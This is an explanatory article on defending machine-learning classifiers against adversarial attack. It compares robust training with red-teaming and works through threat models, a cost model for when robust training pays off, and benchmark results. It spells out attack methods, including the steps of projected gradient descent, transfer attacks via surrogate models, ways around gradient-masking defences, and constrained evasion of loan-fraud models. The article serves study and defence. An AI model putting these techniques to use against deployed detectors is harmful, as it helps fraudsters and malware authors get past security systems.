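# Robust training or red-teaming: defending machine-learning models when attackers may hold the model

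## What the attacker knows, and two ways to prepare for attack

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called parameters, that a training procedure has fitted to example data. Spam filters, malware detectors and face-recognition services all contain such models, and all have opponents who gain when the model gets an answer wrong. Adversarial machine learning is the study of how these opponents attack models and how defenders can respond. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) dates the field to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen changes could get a spam email past a filter while keeping it readable. Interest grew sharply about ten years later, after others found that changes too small for people to notice could make image-recognition networks misclassify photographs.

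Defenders can train the model itself to be harder to fool, which is robust training, or have a red team look for weaknesses and then fix the surrounding system. Robust training takes substantial resources and usually lowers ordinary accuracy. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) argues that most organisations can do without it, except when data is stolen or the model ships inside software that attackers can take apart. In both cases, the attacker may end up holding the model. The choice of defence therefore depends largely on how much holding the model helps an attacker, which can be calculated exactly for simple models.

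### Attacks and threat models

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a model get it wrong. An evasion attack feeds adversarial examples to a finished model in use, such as a malicious program altered so that a detector passes it as harmless. Poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker tampers with the model's training data or training process. Other attacks use a model's answers to extract data from its training set or to copy the model itself. These terms follow *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, numbered AI 100-2.

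Attackers can evade a model with simple techniques. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of phishing pages (fake websites that collect passwords) that had marked 4,600 samples as uncertain. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them, made by cropping, masking and blurring images, with no sign of the mathematical methods common in the research literature.

Any claim that a model resists attack needs a threat model, which is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that without one, the claim is either impossible to refute or trivially false, since an attacker with no limits could swap the image for a different one. Image researchers usually limit the attacker to small changes, for example at most 8/255 of the full brightness range for each pixel value. Real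 attackers don't keep to such limits. The author of a malicious program can alter as much of it as they like, provided it still does its damage. Carlini and colleagues concede this mismatch. Although passing a small-change test does not show that a model will resist realistic attacks, they defend the limit on the ground that a model that fails the test will almost certainly fail more realistic ones.

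### White-box, grey-box and black-box access

With white-box access, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute how each part of an input affects the output. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit inputs and see the answers. Grey-box access is between the two. The attacker may know the architecture (the model's general design), have the training data, or see numerical scores as well as answers.

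Authors disagree about whether white-box access includes the training data. Vassilev and colleagues include it in white-box knowledge, and Raff and colleagues also give their white-box attacker a copy of it. Carlini and colleagues define white-box access by the model and its parameters, and list access to the data among the varieties of black-box access. For evasion, it is better to define white-box access by the parameters, because they are all an attacker needs to compute how a pixel affects the output. Somebody who has extracted a model from a phone app therefore doesn't need the data. Somebody who has only the data has grey-box access, and must train a surrogate model to stand in for the target and hope that the two are similar. Biggio and Roli's typical grey-box attacker does much the same with data from a similar source, labelled where possible by querying the target.

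The definition of white-box access affects how likely the threat seems. If white-box access requires the training data as well as the parameters, it seems possible only after a serious break-in, whereas the parameters alone may be on every customer's device.

Even with black-box access, an attacker usually knows something about the model. Biggio and Roli observe that the attacker at least knows what the model is for, and so roughly what kind of data it was trained on. The attacker can learn more by querying the model. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to evade a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories).

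Since 1883, cryptographers have followed Kerckhoffs' principle, assuming that the attacker knows how the system works and relying only on a small secret such as a key. Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to machine learning and require that a secret be easy to replace and impossible to work out by querying the system. A cryptographic key meets both requirements, but model parameters do poorly on both, because replacing them means training again and the model's answers leak information about them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) is a little more lenient. It allows the parameters to stay secret, but holds that a convincing threat model should at least grant the attacker knowledge of the architecture and training algorithm, and the ability to query the model.

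*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) explains that researchers mostly test defences under white-box access because it permits the strongest attacks and so gives the most accurate measurement. This does not mean that every company must plan for a white-box attacker. Carlini and colleagues say that a spam detector whose model attackers cannot reach needs a very different evaluation from a self-driving car's vision system.

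### What the parameters are worth

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) worked out how much an attacker gains from knowing the parameters in the simplest case, a linear classifier. Such a model multiplies each input value by a fixed weight, adds the products to get a score, and decides by whether the score is above or below zero.

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, or 3,072 values in all, here on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose that each weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and that the attacker may change each value by at most 8/255, about 3% of the range.

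An attacker who knows the signs of the weights raises every value with a positive weight and lowers every value with a negative one. Each change raises the score by only 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.0003, but all 3,072 changes move it in the same direction. The absolute values of the weights add up to 30.72, so the total shift is 8/255 × 30.72, or about 0.96. Reversing every change lowers the score by the same amount.

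An attacker who does not know the signs can only move each value up or down at random. Most of these changes cancel out, so the typical shift in the score grows with the square root of the number of values. Here it is 0.01 × 8/255 × √3,072, or about 0.017, which is about 55 times smaller than the informed attacker's shift. If the original score was 0.5, the informed attacker can lower it to −0.46 and change the classification, while the random attacker will nearly always leave it between 0.45 and 0.55.

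The factor of 55 is the square root of 3,072, so it grows with larger images. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) establishes the same square-root relation for linear classifiers in general, measuring the size of a change as overall distance instead of pixel by pixel. A defender therefore learns very little from testing a model with random noise. Training on noise does not help much either. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on randomly disturbed images of handwritten digits, and the networks still misclassified between 86% and 90% of adversarial examples, about as many as a network without such training.

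The more an attacker knows about the model, the further they can shift its score. In the linear example, an attacker who guesses three out of four signs correctly shifts the score by half the maximum, about 0.48, because each wrong guess cancels a right one. If the model returns its score, the attacker doesn't need to guess. They can submit the image once, then change one value at a time and record how the score changes. After 3,073 queries they have every weight. Queries reveal less about a real network, which is not linear, but the attacker can still use its scores to measure what they cannot look up.

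### Projected gradient descent

In a deep network, the effect of brightening one pixel depends on all the others, so no pixel has a fixed weight. At any particular image, though, the output has a slope with respect to each pixel value, and the list of these slopes is the gradient. Anyone with the parameters can compute the gradient in one pass, using the same procedure as training. Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method moves every pixel value by the full permitted amount in the direction its slope indicates. This is the most damaging permitted change against a linear classifier, but a deep network's slopes shift as the image changes, so several smaller steps work better.

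Projected gradient descent is the standard way of taking those steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used it as follows on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 255:

1. Take an image and its correct label, and add a random change within the limit of 8.
2. Compute the loss, a number that is large when the model's output is far from the correct label, and the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value.
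3. Move each value by 2 in whichever direction raises the loss.
4. If a value is now more than 8 away from the original image, move it back to the limit. This is the projection.
5. Return to step 2, until seven steps are complete.

The attack searches for the change that makes the loss as large as possible, even though its name includes the word "descent". An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer can instead lower the loss for that answer.

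The climb is not guaranteed to end at the highest point. To see how far short it might fall, Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They took this as evidence that no attack using only gradients would do much better, though they granted that isolated points with higher loss might exist. The evidence is good, but it covers only gradient-based search, and an attacker can use another method.

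### Transfer attacks

An attacker without the target model's parameters cannot compute its gradient, but can use a similar model's gradient instead. In a transfer attack, the attacker trains or obtains this surrogate model, runs projected gradient descent on it, and sends the resulting adversarial examples to the target. This often works because models that learn the same task from similar data tend to have similar boundaries between categories. In the linear example, many of the surrogate's weights have the same signs as the target's.

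How many of these attacks succeed depends on how closely the surrogate resembles the target. Mądry and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 network that they had trained to resist attack, and that classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. A seven-step attack computed on the network's own parameters cut its accuracy to 50.0%. Computing the attack on a separately trained copy with the same design and robust training cut accuracy only to 64.2%, and using a copy with ordinary training left it at 86.0%. In this test, then, knowing the defence helped the attacker more than having the real parameters instead of a good copy. Raff and colleagues cite a study of more realistic conditions in which grey-box attacks succeeded at most 33% of the time, against 100% for white-box attacks. Even a 33% success rate may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying.

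### Robust training

Training on adversarial examples predates Mądry and colleagues (Goodfellow and colleagues had done it with their one-step method), but the form that became standard is theirs. They wrote the aim as a single problem, which for a training set of n examples comes to this:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\delta_i\in \mathcal{S}}\ L(\theta,\ x_i+\delta_i,\ y_i)$$

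Here θ stands for the parameters, xᵢ for the i-th input, yᵢ for its correct label and δᵢ for the change made to the input. The set 𝒮 contains every change that the threat model allows, and L is the loss. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding, for each input, the allowed change that causes the largest loss. The outer minimum is the defender's problem of choosing the parameters that make the average of these worst losses over the data as small as possible. Ordinary training is the same formula with every δᵢ fixed at zero.

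In each training step, the program draws a small batch of images and runs projected gradient descent on each one against the current model. It keeps the correct labels, so an altered picture of a cat still counts as a cat. It then computes the loss on the altered images, works out how each parameter affects that loss, and adjusts all the parameters slightly to lower it. The next batch needs fresh attacks because the model has changed and the old adversarial examples may no longer be the worst ones. Much of the added computation comes from running seven attack steps for every update.

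This method is not obviously sound, because updating the parameters also alters the worst change. For smooth functions, a result in optimisation called Danskin's theorem guarantees that the slope at the worst change is a correct direction for the outer problem too. Real networks are not smooth in the required sense, and seven steps find only an approximate maximum, but Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on attacked images still fell steadily.

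In the linear classifier, the worst change always takes 0.96 off the margin by which the score is right. Training against that change therefore favours weights whose absolute values add up to less, and a weight that contributes only a little to correct answers is no longer worth keeping. Raff and colleagues similarly attribute the lower accuracy of robust models to the loss of weak signals that help on ordinary inputs.

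This training protects only against changes in 𝒮, so a model that resists small pixel changes may still fail on a cropped or blurred picture. The protection also depends on the attack used to approximate the inner maximum. When Mądry and colleagues trained with the one-step method and a large limit on the size of changes, the networks fitted that method's adversarial examples and had no resistance to projected gradient descent.

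### Red-team analysis

A red-team analysis is a planned search for weaknesses by people or programs acting as attackers. It covers the whole system and leads to fixes, many of which leave the model unchanged, such as restricting who can send queries. The operator might also retrain the model often enough that an attack stops working before anyone can use it.

Red-teaming differs from robust training in that it finds particular failures one at a time and cannot show that none remain. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because the defender succeeds only if no attack works, and no list of failed attacks can establish that. Their example is a system that fails once in a billion random cases. A million random tests would have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. A red team does far better than random testing because it searches for failures deliberately, but when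 it stops finding them, there may be none left or the team may have run out of ideas. Vassilev and colleagues still see value in such testing because blocking the attacks it finds can make a successful attack take more effort than most attackers are willing to make.

Robust training changes the model's response to a whole set of inputs at once, including ones that nobody has tried, but it does not prove that the model will resist attack either. It is usually measured by robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a model still gets right under the strongest attack tested, within stated limits. The result therefore depends on which attacks the testers thought of. Defences have often looked strong only because they scrambled the gradients, which stops projected gradient descent without removing the adversarial examples. An adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence, can get around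 this by, for instance, estimating the gradients from queries. Vassilev and colleagues report that one group broke 13 published defences with adaptive attacks. Some methods do prove resistance, but they reduce accuracy or require more computation, and their proofs hold only within stated limits.

Testing a robustly trained model is thus a kind of red-teaming, with a narrow target and a clear score. The search is easiest to automate for images, where gradient attacks have consistently found worse cases than people could. For language models, however, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, reported that people still found stronger attacks than programs did. Text consists of separate words, which cannot be changed by 8/255 as a pixel can, and "harmful" has no agreed formula. The inner maximum therefore has neither a clear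 set of allowed changes nor a clear loss.

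## The cost argument that most organisations do not need robust training

Whether robust training is worth the extra computation and lost accuracy depends on how many inputs are attacks and how much damage a successful attack does. Raff and colleagues used these quantities in a short cost model and concluded that most companies should train the most accurate model they can and protect it by other means. They first circulated the argument in 2023 and published a revised version in October 2025. Raff did the work at the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton and has since moved to CrowdStrike, a security software company.

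### The break-even loss of accuracy

Let A be the accuracy of a model with ordinary training (the "normal model") and z the accuracy it would lose through robust training. A fraction p of all inputs are attacks. An ordinary error costs cₙ, and an error on an attack costs cₐ. Raff and colleagues assume that every attack fools the normal model. They assume that attacks have no effect on the robust model, which gets attacked inputs wrong only as often as any others, at a rate of 1 − A + z. Leaving training costs aside, the two models cost the same per input when

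$$c_n(1-p)(1-A)+c_a p \;=\; c_n(1-p)(1-A+z)+c_a p(1-A+z)$$

The left side is the cost of the normal model's ordinary errors plus the cost of the attacks, and the right side is the same sum for the robust model. Collecting the terms in z gives the largest loss of accuracy that a defender should accept:

$$z=\frac{p\,c_a A}{c_n(1-p)+c_a p}$$

When both kinds of error cost the same, this becomes z = pA.

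Suppose that the normal model is right on 95% of ordinary inputs and that 1% of inputs are attacks. Out of 10,000 inputs, all 100 attacks succeed and the model gets 495 of the other 9,900 wrong, for a total of 595 errors. A robust model with 94.05% accuracy over all 10,000 inputs makes the same number of errors. If every error costs the same, the defender should accept a loss of at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy.

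Raff and colleagues reach the same figure, although both versions of their paper have slips in the equations. They simplify the break-even condition to pcₐz + cₙ = p(cₐA + cₙz), but the cₙ on the left should be cₙz. At equal costs the printed equation reduces to pA = 1, which is impossible unless every input is an attack and the normal model is never wrong. In a later equation that includes training costs, they subtract the robust model's errors on attacks instead of adding them. Neither slip affects their results, which follow from the corrected equations. They also say that a robust model helps most when the normal model is least accurate, but this contradicts their formula, since pA rises with A.

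Raff and colleagues acknowledge that equal costs are unrealistic. If a bank's model wrongly approves a loan to an ordinary customer, the customer may repay it or a court may order them to. But a fraudster may already have moved the money to a country that will not cooperate. The two errors could differ in cost by orders of magnitude. If an adversarial error costs 10 times as much as an ordinary one, the tolerable loss in the example rises from 0.95 to about 8.7 points, and at 100 times it rises to about 48.

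These figures need comparing with how much accuracy models lose through robust training. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) took 186 robust image models from a public leaderboard and compared nearly all of them with normal models of the same or a closely related design. The average accuracy loss ranged from 3.5 to 17.5 points across four tests, and was 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255. Bunzel likens a loss of 2 points to an insurance premium that a business might accept, and suggests that a loss of 10 points might make a model unusable.

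If 1% of inputs are attacks, a loss of 7.6 points is eight times too high at equal costs but acceptable at a cost ratio of 10. Whether to avoid robust training therefore depends mainly on p multiplied by the cost ratio, and the recommendation to avoid it holds only if that product is small. The formula alone does not show that this is the case for most companies.

### The cost of training

Raff and colleagues, citing Mądry and colleagues, estimate that robust training can easily take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation as normal training. That looks high for the seven-step method, which computes about eight gradients per update instead of one. Other methods need even less computation. In *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap*, Richards, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) trained their robust models with a one-step attack from a random starting point, which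 earlier researchers had found as effective as projected gradient descent. Lack of expertise may limit organisations more than computation does. Raff and colleagues cite a survey of 28 companies in which only six were ready to assign staff to building robust models.

Let D be the extra training cost divided by the number of predictions the model makes before its next retraining. If every error costs the same amount c, robust training pays only when

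$$c > \frac{D}{pA-z}$$

and only if z is smaller than pA. If z is larger, no error is expensive enough to justify it.

In the same example, with a loss of half a point, pA − z is 0.0045. If robust training adds $100,000 in costs and the model makes a million predictions before its next retraining, D is 10 cents, and robust training is worthwhile only if an error costs more than about $22. With 100 million predictions, that threshold falls to about 22 cents. Training cost therefore matters most for models that make few predictions or need frequent retraining, and it is almost negligible for a large spam filter.

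### When attacks sometimes fail

Real attacks do not always beat a normal model, and they sometimes beat a robust one. Let sₙ be the share of attacks that the normal model gets wrong and sᵣ the share that the robust model gets wrong. Robust training then pays if

$$c_a\,p\,(s_n-s_r) \;>\; c_n(1-p)\,z + D$$

The left side is the damage the robust model prevents, and the right side is the cost of its additional ordinary errors and its training.

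This version puts a value on the attacker's access. With p at 1%, a cost ratio of 10 and training costs ignored, the tolerable loss is 7.1 points if white-box attacks always fool the normal model and fool the robust one 30% of the time. It falls to 2.3 points if grey-box attacks fool the normal model 33% of the time and the robust one 10% of the time. These success rates are illustrative, but they show that the same robust model can be worth buying if a company's attackers hold the model, but not if they must guess.

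Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021), in *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?*, had already derived this rule for the case where all errors cost the same. They advise against robust training when the share of attacked inputs is no more than z / (z + sₙ − sᵣ). Using Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, where robust training lowered ordinary accuracy from 95.2% to 87.3%, they found it worthwhile only if more than about 17% of inputs are attacks. For another set of CIFAR-10 models, the threshold was about 10%. At a cost ratio of 10, these thresholds would fall to about 2% and 1%.

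Better robust models also lower the share of attacked inputs above which robust training is worthwhile. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison correctly classifies 75.28% of images under attack and 93.6% of unaltered images, the latter 5.9 points below the best normal model of any design. If attacks always fool the normal model, the robust model has the lower expected cost when attacks exceed about 7% of inputs, assuming a successful attack costs as much as an ordinary error. If a successful attack costs 10 times as much, the threshold falls to about 0.8%.

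The success rates in the formula are hard to estimate. For grey-box attacks, Raff and colleagues take their figure of "33% or lower" from Richards and colleagues, whose attackers could not query the target and trained surrogate models on images and categories that only partly matched the target's. Richards and colleagues measured success as the fall in the target's accuracy in percentage points, so a 33-point fall from 60% accuracy means the attack overturned more than half of the model's correct answers. One combination of shared images and categories produced a 35-point fall, slightly above the stated maximum of 33.

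Richards and colleagues also found that when both the attacker and the defender used robust training, the target was in most settings less accurate under attack than a normal model would have been, by as much as 5.9 points. The gap was widest when the two models shared few categories. Where the robust model did worse, sₙ − sᵣ is negative, so the defender should not give up any ordinary accuracy for robust training. The experiment allowed much larger pixel changes than the usual 8/255, which may have made robust training look worse than it would in other tests. Still, the result supports Raff and colleagues' advice for companies that can keep both their model and their data secret.

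Testers can also underestimate sₙ badly. In *FraudBench*, Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) ran white-box attacks on models that predict whether borrowers will repay their loans. A loan record must obey certain rules (for example, the instalment must match the amount, term and interest rate), and a borrower can change only some of its fields. When the attack ignored the rules and the testers threw out invalid records afterwards, an average of 3.7 successful attacks remained. When the attack had the same limit on the size of changes but followed the rules from the start and changed only the fields a borrower controls, the average was 2,832.3. A lender that relied on the first test would conclude that its normal model was safe.

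### How often attackers attack

The least certain quantity is p. Samsinger and colleagues estimate it by assuming a rational attacker, who compares the reward for a success with the cost of an attempt and the penalty for a failure. Attempts usually cost little and failures are rarely punished, so even a small chance of success makes an attack worthwhile. Attackers therefore attack every input they control, and p equals the share of inputs they control. Samsinger and colleagues think this share may be as low as 1%, so a defender could reasonably keep the normal model even though attackers use every opportunity to attack.

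Fraud makes up 0.17% of the records in one of the credit-card datasets that Zeng and colleagues use, and 3.5% in a dataset of online payments. An evasion attack on a fraud detector is a fraud that someone wants to pass off as legitimate, so p can hardly exceed the true rate of fraud. With a cost ratio of 10 and the white-box success rates above, the tolerable loss is 1.2 points at the lower rate and 25 points at the higher one. Overall accuracy is a poor guide here, because a detector that never flagged anything would be 99.83% accurate on the card data. A bank would do better to count missed frauds and false alarms separately and give each its own cost.

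Raff and colleagues recommend that every organisation carefully relabel a random sample of its model's predictions, which gives an upper bound on p. If auditors check 1,000 predictions, would recognise any attack among them and find none, they can be 95% confident that p is below about 0.3%. Under Raff and colleagues' original formula, with A still at 95%, this limits the tolerable loss to 2.8 points at a cost ratio of 10. At a ratio of 100 the limit is still 22 points, so the auditors would need a much larger sample. An audit also covers only past predictions, and p may jump when someone publishes the model.

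Samsinger and colleagues expect attackers to attack whenever they can, while Raff and colleagues expect most never to start. They disagree because they treat the attacker's initial costs, such as stealing the target or training a surrogate, differently. Samsinger and colleagues assume, though they admit this is debatable, that the attacker pays these costs whether or not they attack, so the costs cannot deter anyone. Raff and colleagues see the same costs as the main reason white-box attacks are rare. Both can be right about different companies. Stealing a model from a well-protected server may cost more than any attack could earn, but once the model is on every customer's computer, the initial cost is small and Samsinger and colleagues' account fits better.

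*On the Economics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Merkle, Samsinger and colleagues, 2024) presents a later version of the game that distinguishes white-box, grey-box and black-box attackers and uses experiments to estimate success rates and computing costs. Some cheap attacks that earlier researchers had dismissed, including transfer attacks with only a few steps, turned out to be worthwhile. Merkle and colleagues concluded that a rational defender would hide as much of the system as possible. A company that ships its model largely gives up that option.

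### Nine combinations of attack and access

Raff and colleagues apply their cost model to three types of attack at three levels of access. The attacks are evasion, poisoning and what they call inversion, which covers both extracting training data from a model and copying the model itself. They chose the values by judgement rather than measuring them.

| Attack | Black-box access | Grey-box access | White-box access |
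|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Unrealistic: p near zero, z and D large | Unrealistic: p near zero, z and D large | Impractical: p near zero, z and D large |
| Inversion and model stealing | Solvable: p, z and D low | Solvable: p, z and D low | Impractical: p near zero, z high, D infinite |
| Evasion | Realistic: p and z low, D large | Realistic: p and z medium, D large | Impractical: p near zero, z and D large |

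"Realistic" attacks could give the attacker a reasonable chance of success and a measurable effect, so a robust model would be an important defence. "Unrealistic" attacks are unlikely unless the defender has been negligent. "Solvable" attacks could happen, but the defender has effective remedies other than robust training. "Impractical" attacks are possible but require so much information that they would cost the attacker too much.

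Raff and colleagues call poisoning unrealistic partly because it often failed even in tests that favoured the attacker. A defender can also return to an older copy of the data, or cryptographically sign each example and its label so that later tampering shows. They recommend differential privacy against the extraction of personal data. It adds calibrated randomness so that a model's answers reveal little about any one person, and Google, Microsoft and the US Census Bureau have used it.

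Raff and colleagues are less convincing on model theft. They argue that a thief would usually do better to build a new model, since a stolen copy can at best equal the original. This is a good argument about competitors, but an attacker who wants to get past a filter does not need a better model than the victim's. A rough copy is enough if attacks built on it also work on the victim's model. Model stealing can therefore be the first stage of an evasion attack, although the table treats the two separately.

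Raff and colleagues call white-box evasion "impractical" because anyone with that much access probably has an easier way to do harm. In their example, an attacker who wants a patient to receive a false cancer diagnosis would find it far easier to change the medical record than to alter the scan, unnoticed, so that a model misreads it. Similarly, malware authors can hide a program's contents with off-the-shelf "packing" tools instead of computing gradients. Raff and colleagues also define white-box access broadly, to include the training data, which makes the threat seem rarer.

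### The two conditions for robust training

Raff and colleagues then examined eight cases, most of them from Atlas, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the non-profit organisation MITRE. They found robust training most effective in two situations:

- a security breach has led to a theft of data, which makes white-box attacks more likely;
- the model has to run on users' own machines, where a determined attacker can take the software apart and recover its details.

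In all other situations, they concluded, a more thorough red-team analysis and changes to the surrounding system could be enough.

Each condition is based on a single case. Clearview AI, a face-recognition company, left its training data and code exposed, and the security firm Cylance sold a malware detector that ran on customers' computers. In the other six cases, including an attack on Proofpoint's spam filter, Raff and colleagues thought that other measures would be enough or that none were needed. Eight cases are enough to suggest a rule, but too few to show how often it is right.

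The rule's advice also seems to be the opposite of the table's. Raff and colleagues rate white-box evasion as impractical and say it does not warrant a robust model, yet both of their conditions for robust training describe attackers who have white-box access or may soon gain it. They rate black-box and grey-box evasion as realistic, which by their definition makes a robust model important, yet the rule prescribes red-teaming for those attacks.

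For white-box evasion, the explanation is the value of p. The verdicts describe an average company, and the 2025 version adds a warning to the 2023 one that an attack judged impractical may still be a realistic concern for a particular company. Most companies keep their models on their own servers. If 0.01% of a company's inputs are white-box attacks, the tolerable loss in the white-box example is 0.07 points, and robust training is not worthwhile. If the figure is 1%, as it might be for a company that ships its model to people with a motive to fool it, the tolerable loss is 7.1 points. That company should start from its own value of p, because the verdict would mislead it even though it is reasonable for the average company.

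Against black-box and grey-box evasion, the defender still has cheaper things to try than robust training. Raff and colleagues suggest requiring a credit card or a security key before anyone can send queries, adding hand-written rules beside the model, and retraining every few months. The cost model omits these measures because it compares a robust model with an unprotected normal one. It should compare the robust model with a normal model after the red team's fixes. If the fixes stop half of the attacks in the grey-box example, the tolerable loss falls from 2.3 points to 1.2. These fixes do less against an attacker who holds the model, who can test attacks privately and submit only the ones that work.

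### A secondary line of defence

Raff and colleagues call robust training a "secondary line of defense" because they think white-box attacks necessarily follow a security breach. Their own second condition is an exception, since a customer who takes apart software on their own computer has not breached the company's security. The company has no earlier defence that could have kept the model out of reach, so robust training belongs among the primary defences for shipped models.

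For models on a company's own servers, "secondary" is a fair description, as the cost model shows. Suppose a company sees a 10% chance that someone will steal its model while it is in use, and expects white-box attacks only if that happens. Robust training lowers the model's accuracy from the first day, but its protection is useful only if the model is stolen. The tolerable accuracy loss in the white-box example therefore falls from 7.1 points to 0.7, and few robust models lose that little.

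The company could instead train a robust model in advance and deploy it only after a theft. It would still pay for the training, but it would not lose accuracy until the switch. This plan depends on the company noticing the theft. After the switch, the stolen parameters would no longer match the deployed model, although the attacker could still use the old model as a surrogate for the new one.

The tolerable loss depends heavily on what the thief took. A thief with only the training data has grey-box access, so the tolerable loss may be closer to the grey-box figure. Such a thief doesn't have the model itself, but is better placed than the attackers in Richards and colleagues' work, who usually had only part of the target's data.

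### High-risk institutions

Raff and colleagues name several kinds of organisation for which adversarial attacks are a special risk:

- governments and their suppliers, whose opponents include other states with the resources to try many kinds of attack at once;
- banks and other financial institutions, which attackers target continuously because the rewards are high;
- commercially successful companies whose models go into other companies' software, where one compromised model could affect all the customers further down the chain.

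They do not expect hospitals to face many such attacks yet, because criminals make more money with less effort from ransomware, malicious software that locks an organisation's files until it pays.

This list does not match the two conditions. A bank may keep its fraud detector on its own servers and never suffer a breach, so it meets neither condition, yet it has a high cost ratio and faces constant attacks. In the extended formula, the list identifies organisations where p or cₐ is large, while the two conditions identify cases where sₙ is large. A large value for any of the three can justify robust training if the other two are not too small. Some evidence suggests that banks in particular should consider it. Of the defences Zeng and colleagues tested on financial data, robust training was the strongest, while clipping unusual values before they reached the model was unreliable.

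Raff and colleagues recommend that organisations on the list begin with a risk assessment, in which staff or outside specialists list the models in use, the plausible attacks on each and the circumstances that would make them possible. The organisations should then make the highest-risk models more robust, preferably with methods that use knowledge of the particular problem, which can give better protection at a lower cost than general ones. At the same time, they should reduce risk by means other than machine learning. Raff and colleagues give the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from live Twitter messages and began to post racist remarks after users fed it abuse. They argue that having people screen the incoming data and approve each update would have cost little compared with the public outcry or with building a robust version of Tay.

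Other organisations should not rule out robust training permanently. Raff and colleagues expect attackers to choose whatever takes the least effort, which at present is usually a stolen password or a packed file. As ordinary security closes those routes, fooling the model may become the easiest one left, so they advise companies to include robustness in their long-term plans.

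## How much robust training withstands: image benchmarks and Go

Robust training is worth doing only if the resulting model resists attackers who hold its parameters. Most of the evidence on this comes from image recognition, where researchers have tested models under common rules for years. The board game Go is a harder test because attackers are not limited to small changes to the input.

### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

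RobustBench is a public leaderboard of robust image models. Its organisers started it because researchers had published more than 3,000 papers on the subject and it was still unclear which defences worked. It measures robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, three of which compute gradients from the model's parameters. The two best-known tests use CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255, and ImageNet, with changes of up to 4/255. ImageNet has larger photographs, in 1,000 categories.

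In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues reached 73.71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 93.68% accuracy on unaltered images. The current leader, also from 2024, uses the same network design and adds a filter for small fluctuations inside the network, which raises robust accuracy to 75.28%. In July 2026, Bunzel found no model newer than 2024 anywhere on the leaderboard.

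The leaderboard's best ImageNet model has 62.12% robust accuracy and 78.80% ordinary accuracy, but others have reported better results elsewhere. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a billion-parameter model on more than a billion web images and reached 71.0% robust and 83.9% ordinary accuracy at the same perturbation limit. In *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) reported 71.54% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, which is about half a point better if they used the same limit.

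*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared many image models and found that AutoAttack reduced nearly all those without robust training to below 10% accuracy. The study switched to weaker attacks because AutoAttack left too little difference between the models to measure.

Robust training therefore makes a large difference, but white-box attackers can still make the leading CIFAR-10 model misclassify about one in five of the images it would otherwise get right. Including the images it misclassifies without an attack, the model gets about 25% of attacked images wrong, close to the 30% assumed in the earlier cost example.

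That percentage is an average over test images, and some attackers can choose their image. If an attacker has ten suitable images and each has an independent 25% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 94%. An attacker who holds the model can try them all privately first. Robust training therefore protects better against an attacker who must use one particular input than against one who can use any of a large number.

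### Hidden gradients and AutoAttack

Researchers settled on a common test after many defences had turned out to be much weaker than they looked. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference in 2018, all supposed to withstand white-box attacks but without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on making gradients useless to the attacker. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, describes the three ways of doing this, and Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found a way around each:

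- **Shattered gradients.** The defence includes a step with no useful slope, such as rounding pixel values, where a tiny change has either no effect or a sudden one. The attackers ran the image through the real defence, but computed the gradient as if the rounding step had left the image unchanged. Since rounding changes an image only slightly, this gradient was accurate enough.
- **Stochastic gradients.** The defence alters each image at random, for example by resizing it, so every gradient points in a somewhat different direction. The attackers averaged the gradient over many random alterations.
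- **Exploding or vanishing gradients.** The defence passes the image through a network many times, and multiplying so many slopes together gives a number that is either enormous or close to zero. The attackers searched among images that the repeated step leaves unchanged, so they didn't need to compute slopes through it.

Both defences that did not hide their gradients used robust training, and one of them was Mądry and colleagues' method. This is a large part of why robust training became the main defence for images.

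Researchers who test their own defence can also easily overestimate it if they choose a poor step size or stop the attack too soon. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020, sets these values automatically. Two of its four attacks are versions of projected gradient descent with different losses, and a third looks for the smallest change that alters the model's answer. The fourth changes square patches at random and keeps the changes that help. It uses only the model's scores, so it can succeed even when the gradients are useless. A model gets credit for an image only if all four attacks fail.

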